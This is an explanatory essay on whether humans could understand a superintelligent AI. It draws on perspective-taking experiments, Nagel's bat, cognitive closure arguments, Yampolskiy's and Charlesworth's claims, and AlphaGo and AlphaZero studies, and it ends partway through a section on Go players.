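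The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements of opinion, on a seven-point scale. People who could use any strategy got 4.9 of the 20 exactly right, while random guessing would get about three. Another group, who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as though they were living it, got about four right. That drop could be due to chance, but their predictions were also further from their partners' actual answers on average, and that difference was statistically significant.

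A third group spent the five minutes asking their partners about the statements. They got 8.6 right, though they heard the answers in ordinary conversation and still had to convert them into numbers. Other people, who could ask about only half of the statements, improved on those but did no better than the first group on the rest. Eyal and colleagues had deliberately used statements whose answers were unrelated, so this result probably understates how much questions about one topic reveal about others. In ordinary life, a person's answer about religion may reveal something about their politics.

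Asking questions didn't make people much more aware of how well they understood their partners. Across all the groups, people thought they had got 13.7 answers right on average, but they had got only 6.2. Those who had asked about every statement were hardly more confident than those who had asked about none.

Unlike goldfish, which cannot ask people anything, humans could question a superintelligence, and it could presumably answer in whichever human language they preferred. This difference is large, and people would be mistaken to neglect it and try to imagine what it is like to be the machine.

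Eyal and colleagues point out that asking can also mislead, because people may lie and are often wrong about why they do what they do, even if they can say accurately what they believe or feel. An AI might be in the same position. Vinge's reply to Hanson described a superhuman mind whose best ideas come from an intuition it cannot explain. Such a mind could answer every question honestly without making its reasoning any clearer. The couples also had concepts in common, so when a wife said she disliked small cars, her husband knew what a car was. Her answers gave him information he lacked, but they could not have given him a concept he was unable to form.

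### When one person is much cleverer

If a gap in intelligence prevents understanding, some sign of this might appear between people. Classrooms offer many examples of a gap in knowledge. Schroeder and colleagues describe a lesson in which the teacher, Deborah Ball, asked a class to name the fraction marked on a number line. The answer was three-quarters, but one girl said seven-eighths. Ball recognised the common mistake of counting every mark on the line instead of starting from zero. Ball knew more and understood the girl, but the goldfish comparison is about whether the one who knows less can understand the one who knows more. The girl could not have explained why Ball chose to discuss the wrong answer in front of everyone, but she could have asked, and Ball could have told her in terms a child would follow.

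It is easier for teachers to understand their students than the reverse, but nobody seems to have good measurements of how well teachers do it. Schroeder and colleagues know of no study that has used Ickes' method to test how accurately teachers infer their students' thoughts during lessons.

People who think the intelligence gap matters sometimes cite *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), a study in which 379 middle managers took intelligence tests and people who worked with them rated their leadership. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of around 120, then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak decades earlier, reasoning that a leader benefits from being cleverer than the group but becomes hard for the others to follow if too far ahead.

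The study is weak evidence about comprehension because it didn't test it. Raters described how a manager behaved, but weren't asked to explain the manager's plan or predict the next decision. A very clever manager may get poor marks for being impatient or bored, or for giving long answers in meetings. Relatively few people score well above 120, so the falling part of the curve also depends on fewer managers than the rising part. And people 20 or 30 IQ points apart still share a language and most of their concepts. A better test would have people of different abilities explain plans to one another, then check how much the listeners could explain back.

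### Guessing what a language model will get right

People already work with nonhuman minds, or at least with programs that answer questions as though they had minds. To use a language model sensibly, they need some idea of when it will be right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form that idea. They collected about 19,000 examples in which someone saw how a respondent answered one question and then judged whether the same respondent would answer another correctly.

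People predicted what a model could do in fairly consistent ways. Someone who solves a hard physics problem can usually do arithmetic, and people expected much the same of a model. But models at the time could fail at something easy after succeeding at something hard. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had led people to trust them too much. Those models are now old and their error rates are out of date, but the users' mistake may last longer because it came from assuming that a model's abilities are arranged like a person's.

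Asking a model to explain its answers does not necessarily help people judge them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgements improved when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. Those probabilities contained useful information about the model's reliability that its usual explanations did not convey.

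These experiments are more about how hard a mind is to predict than how hard it is to understand, but they show that people's usual ways of reading minds can mislead them when the other mind is built differently. Researchers have since developed ability scales for making such predictions from measurements instead of hunches.

### Which limits notes, time and teamwork relieve

Writing things down helps most with working memory, because someone who can hold only four items in mind can still consult a list of four thousand. Notes and patience also make nested beliefs easier to follow, and Wilson and colleagues think people could go well beyond five layers with spreadsheets and enough motivation. With time, friends can learn about each other's lives, and players of the guessing game can build on earlier rounds. Teams can divide up anything that can be split into parts, as engineers do with an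 aircraft.

Halford's interactions are harder to work around. Participants could see the graphs the whole time, so the difficulty wasn't remembering the data. A team couldn't have divided the problem by giving each member one variable, because the effect of each depended on all the others. Someone with a pencil could still reach the correct answer by going through the combinations one by one, but this would be closer to verification than to understanding. People might be able to grasp the whole pattern if they could find a new concept that combines several of the variables.

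Notes and colleagues don't help people understand a mind that gives misleading answers or cannot report its own reasons. They also help less than they should when people don't realise they need them. For example, a partner who expects to have got 14 out of 20 answers right sees little reason to ask another question.

None of these limits is clearly a case of cognitive closure. Halford's academics knew what a five-way interaction was, even though they couldn't read one from a graph, and a person who gets the question about Gran wrong can follow the explanation afterwards. But experiments like these could hardly have found closure in humans. A human had to write every question and know the answer, so no question could require a thought that no human can have.

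## Bats, and whether some thoughts are beyond any human

Philosophers who think some thoughts are beyond any human have often started with bats. Most bats find their way by echolocation, which few people ever use, and nobody can say from experience what it is like for a bat. Scientists can still explain in some detail how echolocation works, so bats are a good case for asking how much people can learn about a mind very different from their own.

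### How bats use echoes

In the 1790s, Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly around a room without hitting anything, and Louis Jurine found that bats with blocked ears could not. This was puzzling because flying bats seemed silent. In 1938 Donald Griffin, then a student at Harvard, held bats in front of a physicist's detector for very high-pitched sound and discovered that they were calling constantly. He and Robert Galambos then flew bats through a row of wires about 30 centimetres apart. Covering a bat's eyes didn't affect how well it dodged the wires, but plugging its ears or holding its mouth shut made it blunder into them. The bats had to be locating the wires by the echoes of their own calls, an ability Griffin named echolocation.

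Later researchers worked out how bats use echoes to locate things. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres a second, so the echo from a moth 1.7 metres away comes back a hundredth of a second after the call. Some bats have nerve cells that respond only when an echo arrives after a particular delay, which differs from cell to cell. Horseshoe bats also lower the pitch of their calls as they fly forwards, which cancels out the rise in pitch that their movement causes in the echoes.

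In the 1970s James Simmons understood enough of this to deceive bats. He trained them to go to the nearer of two objects, then replaced the objects with loudspeakers that played the bats' calls back to them after a delay. The bats went to the loudspeaker with the shorter delay, as though it were the nearer object. His success in simulating an object for them shows that he knew a good deal about how bats perceive the world.

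### What it is like to be a bat

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, accepted such research but argued that it leaves out what echolocating is like for the bat. He defined an animal as conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal, for the animal itself. He chose bats because they are mammals, and hardly anyone doubts that mammals have experiences. People are less sure about wasps and flounders.

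Nagel found that he could not learn what it is like for a bat to be a bat by imagining it. When he imagined having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic, he learned at best what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. He had only human experiences to work from, and although he could add to them or take parts away, none of them was an experience of sonar.

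Nagel saw no such obstacle to studying the bat's brain. Human scientists can investigate its nerve cells as they would anything else in nature, and he thought that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. A Martian without eyesight could understand lightning as a physical event. It would miss only how lightning looks to people, and physicists understand lightning better without relying on that. In Nagel's view, experiences are different, because how an experience seems to the creature having it is what needs explaining.

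Nagel allowed that people might understand something of a bat's experience. In a footnote he mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and suggests that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine the bat's much finer sonar. He thought that understanding another creature's experience comes in degrees and is incomplete even between two people. He also hoped researchers would develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings that cannot have them. He thought that telling a person blind from birth that red is like the sound of a trumpet was little use, but that the structure of vision might be easier to convey. A blind person can learn, for example, that orange lies between red and yellow.

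### Explaining a mind without sharing its experience

The goldfish comparison is about explaining a mind, not sharing its experience. If Vinge's goldfish had felt his enthusiasm during the interview without knowing what an interview was, it would have been as clueless as before. People who want to know why an AI chose a plan, or what it will do next, also need an explanation.

If understanding another mind meant sharing its experience, the goldfish comparison would apply in both directions. People are far more intelligent than goldfish, but they don't know what it is like to be one, any more than a goldfish knows what it is like to be a person. Bats and Martians would have the same trouble imagining human experience that humans have imagining theirs. The trouble comes from how different two creatures are, and neither has to be more intelligent than the other. A superintelligence might also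 have no experiences at all, in which case a full explanation of how it worked would leave no experience out.

Shared experience does make explaining easier, though. Someone who has been hungry doesn't need to study digestion to guess why a child is crying just before lunch. People may have no such shortcut with an AI, or may think they have one when they don't. They would have to learn about it through experiments, as Griffin learned about bats.

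### Facts that no human could grasp

Nagel also drew a more general conclusion from the bat. He thought it would be foolish to doubt that some facts will always escape people, if only because humanity won't last for ever. For example, the infinite numbers of different sizes that Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone five centuries earlier. Nagel also thought cognitive closure was possible, meaning that some facts might remain out of reach even if humanity did last for ever.

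Nagel argued that people can have good reason to believe there are facts no human could state. Sonar presumably feels like something quite specific to a bat, and no human language can express that feeling. If he is right, this is a real case of closure, but it concerns how something feels, so it gives little reason to think that a plan, a machine or a scientific theory could be closed to humans in the same way.

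Other philosophers have argued for closure about scientific questions too, and Vlerick and Boudry (2017) review several of them in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which people could never solve. The human brain evolved to find food, mates and shelter, so it would be surprising if it could also understand everything in the universe. Charles Darwin similarly wondered, in a letter of 1881, why anyone should trust the convictions of a human mind that developed from those of lower animals, when nobody would trust a monkey's.

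The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that some thoughts are beyond any human, but it doesn't show which ones. It also depends on treating human minds as one more case in a series of animal minds, which Hanson disputed.

Colin McGinn made the most detailed case for closure, which he defined as a limit on the concepts a mind can ever form. Vlerick and Boudry point out that many other limits on knowledge do not count as closure. We cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where we are, and a cleverer creature in the same place could not observe it either. If some events in nature are truly random, even a perfect mind could not predict them. Failing to learn something for lack of time or money is not closure either. If a superintelligence surprised people for any of these reasons, that would not show that their minds were closed to its thinking.

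McGinn thought humans could not grasp how brains produce consciousness, or the solutions to other old philosophical problems such as free will and the nature of the self. He was sure that the explanations exist and involve nothing supernatural. He argued that people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. This works for a chemical compound, but he could not see how consciousness could be assembled from nerve cells this way.

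Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasoning does not easily apply to how an AI works. A neural network is made of a vast number of simple parts, and the people who build it know the rules for combining them. If a superintelligence were conscious, its consciousness might be a mystery in Chomsky's sense, but McGinn gives no reason to think that its choice of a site for a power station would be a mystery too. A defender of cognitive closure would need other evidence, such as distinctions inside language models that match no human concept.

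### Theories people can use but not picture

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn used "understand" in two senses: having a true and connected account of something, and finding a theory intuitive. McGinn supported his case by describing bewilderment, with heads spinning and consciousness seeming "eerie". That is evidence that the true theory might never feel right to people, which Vlerick and Boudry call psychological closure, but not that people could never have the theory.

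A theory can make perfect sense and be false, like Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, or be true, as far as anyone can tell, without making sense. Hardly anyone can picture a particle being in two places at once, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to calculate accurately how particles will behave. Mathematicians calculate with infinities that they struggle to imagine. Equations let physicists get right answers about things they can't picture, just as a ruler can show that two lines in an optical illusion are equal even though they still look unequal.

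Intuition can also change. The ideas that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space all went against common sense when they were new, but few people find them difficult now. Vlerick and Boudry claim to show only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, not that the human mind can understand everything.

This is good news for people who hope to understand a superintelligence, since a correct theory of it would be useful even if it never felt natural. But Vlerick and Boudry say understanding requires a coherent network of ideas that fits the facts, so an accurate record isn't enough. Someone who owns the hard drive that stores an AI has a perfectly accurate record of it and may understand nothing about it.

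A superintelligence could also give people a theory that no human would ever have found. Nagel describes a similar situation, in which somebody who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly weeks later. They have excellent reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be so. People might be in the same position with the AI's theory if it passed every test they could devise and they still could not see how it could be true. They would have verified the theory without understanding it, as mathematicians have with some proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

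### Are humans universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues that no explanation is beyond humans. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. On his view, an AI that could also do this would be the same kind of thing as a person, however fast it was, and no higher kind exists.

The idea comes from computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right program and enough memory. That is why a cheap laptop can run the same programs as a supercomputer, only more slowly. Number systems make a similar jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but the ten digits from 0 to 9 can write any whole number. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter but wouldn't let anyone write new ones. Deutsch thinks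 humans made a jump like this with explanations. If an AI differed from people only in speed and memory, people could make up the difference with computers, just as they have long extended their memories with pencil and paper.

Turing's result is not enough to support this, because even a programmable calculator is universal in his sense if it has enough memory, and nobody thinks a calculator can explain anything. Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that people can create any possible explanation, and there is no proof of that comparable to Turing's. Such a claim also needs care because a system can be universal for one purpose and still need extending for another. The ten digits are enough to write every whole number, for example, but no finite string of them gives the exact square root of 2.

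Critics also point out that Turing's machine has unlimited memory, while people do not. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that humans might belong to the same class of computer as a superintelligence if they had infinite time, but argues that in practice they belong to a different one. He compares humans with the simplest machines in computer science, which have a fixed amount of memory and so cannot do some tasks that larger machines can, such as checking whether the brackets in a formula match. A machine that can track only seven open brackets will fail on a formula with eight open at once, however long it runs, just as it would if it could not match brackets at all.

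A defender of Deutsch can fairly reply that the AI is finite too, and that a person checking brackets can write them down. But Halford's academics could not take in five interacting variables even with the graphs in front of them, and a person with notes could get stuck in the same way until somebody found a concept that combined the parts. Deutsch would say that people can always invent such a concept. His critics doubt it, and neither side can settle the question in general.

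### Running a language model by hand

A person with a pencil can in principle do anything a language model does. The model turns text into numbers, does a long series of multiplications and additions with them, and uses the result to pick the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each token. Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 100 billion operations, ignoring some extra work that depends on the text's length.

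A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 3,200 years to produce one token. A reply of 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, would take close to a million years.

Calculating one token by hand would be much faster if everyone on Earth shared the work. Each person would do about 12 operations. Passing the results along in the right order would take far longer than the arithmetic, but a schoolchild could do any of the steps. Each person would know only their own few calculations, such as 0.31 times 2.4, and nobody would know why the model produced that word.

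In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment about following steps of this sort. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. The man finds the shapes in his book, follows the instructions and pushes other shapes back. The people outside read these as sensible answers, but the man doesn't understand the questions or his replies.

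Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. He used this "Chinese room" to argue that a computer cannot understand language merely by running a program. Many critics replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head without understanding a word. Philosophers still disagree about the argument, but both sides accept that following the rules does not teach the man Chinese. So even if Searle was wrong about computers, a person could follow every step of an AI's thinking and understand none of it.

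This weakens the claim that universality guarantees understanding, at least if universality only means being able to carry out any computation. Deutsch means more than that, and would expect the people doing the arithmetic to look for an explanation of what it achieves. Scientists often find such explanations. Forecasters understand a storm by its fronts and areas of low pressure, although the computer that predicts it does more arithmetic than they could check in many lifetimes. This works because the weather has patterns that can be described briefly. Whether people could understand a superintelligence in the same way depends on whether its decisions have such patterns too.

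### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced AI. *Unexplainability* is the claim that, for certain decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* is the claim that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

His main example is an AI that decides whether to approve a mortgage by weighing 100 facts about the applicant. If it reported all 100 facts and how its network combined them, the applicant would learn very little. If it mentioned only the two most important, the explanation would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

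The bank could test whether the 98 facts mattered by varying them and seeing whether the decision changed. If it stayed the same for every realistic combination, then a short explanation, such as income and debt, would be a good account of why this applicant did not get the loan. In another case the 98 facts might matter, and a short explanation would mislead. So the trade-off is severe for some decisions and hardly matters for others.

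Yampolskiy argues that the problem cannot always be avoided. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the information behind a decision. Computers store information as strings of 0s and 1s. There are eight strings of length three but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter version. The same is true for strings of any length, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

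The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look random. An AI that has learned from the world has picked up patterns, and patterns make a string compressible. The argument therefore leaves open whether any actual decision of an AI is too complicated to shorten. It also requires the shorter version to keep every detail, yet engineers can explain why a bridge fell without listing the position of every bolt. Yampolskiy considers having the AI make only decisions that it can explain, but he rejects the idea because those decisions would not always be the best ones. People who care more about oversight than about the best possible decision might be happy with that trade-off.

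Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some truths unprovable. Yampolskiy reasons that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about. The argument has another difficulty, because when a program finishes and produces an answer, the record of its steps can be turned into a proof that it produces that answer, though the proof may be absurdly long. Gödel's result might prevent anyone from proving that the decision was the best one possible, but that is different from explaining how the AI reached it.

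Yampolskiy is more persuasive about practical limits. He notes that any neural network can in principle be rewritten as a huge decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read but would not understand. The hand calculation suggests he is right. He also says that a non-trivial explanation cannot be both accurate and understandable, but mathematics has plenty of counterexamples. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction fits on half a page, leaves nothing out and makes sense to many teenagers.

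He also suggests that humans could not understand any idea that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This is true almost by definition, but IQ scores compare people with one another, and nobody knows how to work out what score an idea requires. As further support, he mentions that people often cannot explain their own decisions or how they recognise a face. If so, people already manage to live with one another despite making decisions they cannot explain.

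### What Charlesworth's theorem proves

Yampolskiy also cites the Comprehensibility Theorem, by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, whose name suggests that it directly answers whether people could understand an AI. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains what the theorem does and doesn't establish.

The theorem is about halting problems. A halting problem is the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. These questions can be very hard, even for short programs. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can work through the positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and stop if *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Showing that it never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Turing proved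 that no program can answer every halting problem correctly.

Charlesworth considers a program, S, that tries to answer halting problems, and an agent (a person, a team or another machine) who studies it. Suppose the agent knows S so well that, for any halting problem, the agent can prove whether S would give a wrong answer and can work out S's answer. Then, by the theorem, the agent can settle at least one halting problem that S cannot.

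The proof uses a program, Contrary, designed to defeat S. Contrary first runs S to check whether Contrary itself will stop. If S outputs "yes", Contrary loops forever. If S outputs "no", Contrary stops at once. If S never outputs an answer, Contrary waits forever. In all three cases, S fails to give the right answer.

The agent can do better. If the agent proves that S answers wrongly, the opposite answer must be right. If the agent proves that S does not answer wrongly, then S must never answer at all, since it cannot be right about Contrary. In that case Contrary runs for ever, and the agent can prove this too. (The published proof is more careful, because arguments in which a program refers to itself can easily go wrong.)

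Now suppose S is an exact simulation of the agent. S can then settle every halting problem the agent can, so the agent does not do better on any of them. The agent therefore cannot know the simulation as thoroughly as the theorem supposes. Charlesworth connects this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that people do not really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. If fully understanding a thing requires being able to prove such facts about a program that simulates it, then nobody can fully understand themselves. Charlesworth takes no position on whether Knuth was right.

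The theorem assumes less about the agent than earlier arguments from Gödel did. Those arguments required a mind that never contradicts itself, whereas Charlesworth's agent can make any number of mistakes about other things, as long as it is right about S. In other respects, he requires much more than people usually mean by understanding a piece of software. The agent has to be right about S on infinitely many questions, must be able to give proofs in a formal system that extends ordinary arithmetic, and has unlimited time.

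The theorem does not rule out humans understanding a superintelligence, even in this demanding sense. It implies only that humans who did could beat the AI on at least one halting problem, which could be Contrary, built specifically to make the AI fail. The AI could still outdo them at everything else. Ruling out human understanding would require the further assumption that the AI can settle every halting problem humans can. This is automatically true of an exact simulation of a person, but not of a superintelligence. Charlesworth writes that the theorem appears to restrict only how far an agent can understand itself by deduction.

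That restriction would also apply to a superintelligence trying to understand itself, so it has little to do with one mind being far more intelligent than another. Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself, but this follows only if every explanation must meet the theorem's standard. For example, a woman can tell her neighbour why she took an umbrella even if she could never settle the Contrary program for a simulation of her own brain.

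## Chess and Go programs that outplay every human

Watching how people fare against programs that outplay them is a more practical test than any theorem. Chess players have the longest experience of this. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for about twenty years no human has had a realistic chance in an even match against the best programs. In Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, the best human players stayed ahead of programs until 2016. These programs can do almost nothing except play, so they are far from superintelligent. But they clearly play better than any human, and many people have spent years trying to learn from them.

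### Predicting the result but not the moves

A club player facing a modern chess program cannot predict its tenth move but knows the program will win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program gets more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of their outcome.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why some of the moves have to remain unpredictable. Anyone who could tell, without a computer, exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People who play worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all of its moves, but they can predict some. If a player takes the program's queen and the program can take back, a beginner can usually guess that it will.

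We can be confident about the result because we know who is playing. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that we can be equally unsure of the next move in two games and still expect very different results. An opponent who chose moves by rolling dice would be at least as hard to predict as a grandmaster, but much easier to beat.

Chess players put numbers on these expectations with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating goes up with wins and down with losses, by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

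1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

For a gap of 800 points, *D*/400 is 2, and 10<sup>2</sup> is 100, so the expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about one point, from one win or two draws. A good club player rated 2000 faces this gap against a leading grandmaster rated 2800. The formula includes nothing about openings, endgames or how either player thinks, so a person can use it to forecast a match without understanding chess.

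### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. The 37th move of the second game astonished viewers. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), the commentators said almost unanimously that no human would have played it. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous autumn, first thought the move was odd, then found it beautiful. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He lost that game and lost the match 4–1.

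Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict a human's next move. The AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reprinted by History of Information. AlphaGo played it anyway because it had also trained on millions of games against itself, and that training made the move look likely to succeed. The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it was to understand.

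AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to stop the opponent's area from growing. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where teachers had advised against it because it gives the opponent so much secure territory along the side. 경향신문's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃*, an anniversary article in a South Korean newspaper, reports that people first took the move for a mistake and later credited it with deciding the game. Players already knew the technique and had the concepts to make sense of the move, but they had misjudged how much such a stone was worth.

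Move 37 was therefore unpredictable and, for a while, baffling, but it is a poor example of cognitive closure and a better one of opacity. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that the team had "no idea what moves it will come up with", although the team had made the training data and algorithms itself. Dean reports that a DeepMind engineer, in a documentary about the match, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". They could both be right, because the team knew how AlphaGo learned but could not trace through the numbers in its network why it preferred that point to all the others. Players today can explain why the move was good, but the program may have arrived at it in some other way.

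### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

Go players made sense of move 37 by studying the board. Researchers can also look inside a program for ideas that people don't have, then try to teach people those ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. PNAS later published a version of the work.

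An earlier study by Tom McGrath and others found some human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. Studies of this type test whether a simple formula can calculate something people care about, such as the safety of the king, from the numbers a network computes for a position. Nobody had taught AlphaZero these concepts, so it had developed them on its own. But this method can only find concepts that researchers choose to test for, so Schut and colleagues needed one that could also find others.

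AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to explore how the game might continue. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice. The chosen line might activate more pieces, for example, or avoid losing one.

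For each position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, that could stand for the concept. To score a position, they multiplied each number in *v* by the matching number in *z* and added up the results, which mathematicians write as *v* · *z*. They required the preferred line (+) to score at least as high as the rejected line (−) at every step:

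*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

The researchers reversed the inequality for a concept that AlphaZero was trying to avoid. Many lists of numbers pass this test, so they chose the one with the smallest total, which tends to leave most of the numbers at zero and keeps the concept simple.

The researchers first checked the method on concepts that humans had already labelled. In one of the network's main layers, the lists gave the right ordering in 99% of new cases for individual chess pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for the concepts that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. When they strengthened a strategic theme inside AlphaZero's network, the program could get better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that it was using the concept and not just storing it.

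### Filtering for ideas that are new and teachable

Many of the candidates the method produced were useless because people already knew the idea or it applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues tried to avoid simple ideas from the start by using only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

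Schut and colleagues tested which of the remaining concepts were new by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and as many from games between strong humans, through the network. The two sets were about equally varied to begin with. Deeper in the network, AlphaZero's positions took more independent patterns to describe than the human ones, 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both stages.

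A concept that passes the second test is rare in the recorded games of strong players, so it is probably new. But some grandmaster may have thought of it and never had a chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters take the test

Four of the world's best players tried to learn the surviving concepts. They were the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion the following year. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then went through the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero chose. Nobody explained the concepts in words. Finally, the players solved new puzzles on the same concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

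Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages without saying whose they are. The number of puzzles at each stage shows how many correct answers the percentages represent:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If each answer were an independent trial, chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in 25. But one player's answers are not independent, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who spent the middle stage on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made that comparison with their student network. The second set of puzzles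 may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

The players' comments suggest that they were doing more than matching moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. One grandmaster had moved it straight there. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the detour clever and explained that the pawn move spoiled one of Black's plans and gave White a weakness to attack. In one continuation, that weakness made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

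Teaching failed for a different concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle, missing some of its finer points, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be especially hard or need more examples. Players in the final stage also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their old habits more.

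Most of the new concepts seem to have been unusual combinations of familiar ones. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches play more readily between sides of the board. It never learned the rules of thumb that teachers give beginners, such as bringing the king to safety early. The grandmasters mainly had to weigh familiar considerations differently, which is easier than forming a concept unlike any they already had.

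The study is good evidence that exceptional humans can learn at least some ideas missing from human games. It cannot show that they could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas, because the researchers deliberately discarded any concept that their student network could not learn. If AlphaZero had ideas that nobody could be taught, they would be among the discarded concepts, along with many that were familiar or useless. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they look for unfamiliar concepts in language models. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating far more than a person can, which puzzles cannot teach.

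### What Go players learned after 2016

Go players began learning from AlphaGo almost immediately. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* quotes one who felt that a week of the match had improved their game. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professionals as a whole had improved, using 5.8 million moves from their games between 1950 and 2021 and looking only at the first 60 moves of each game.

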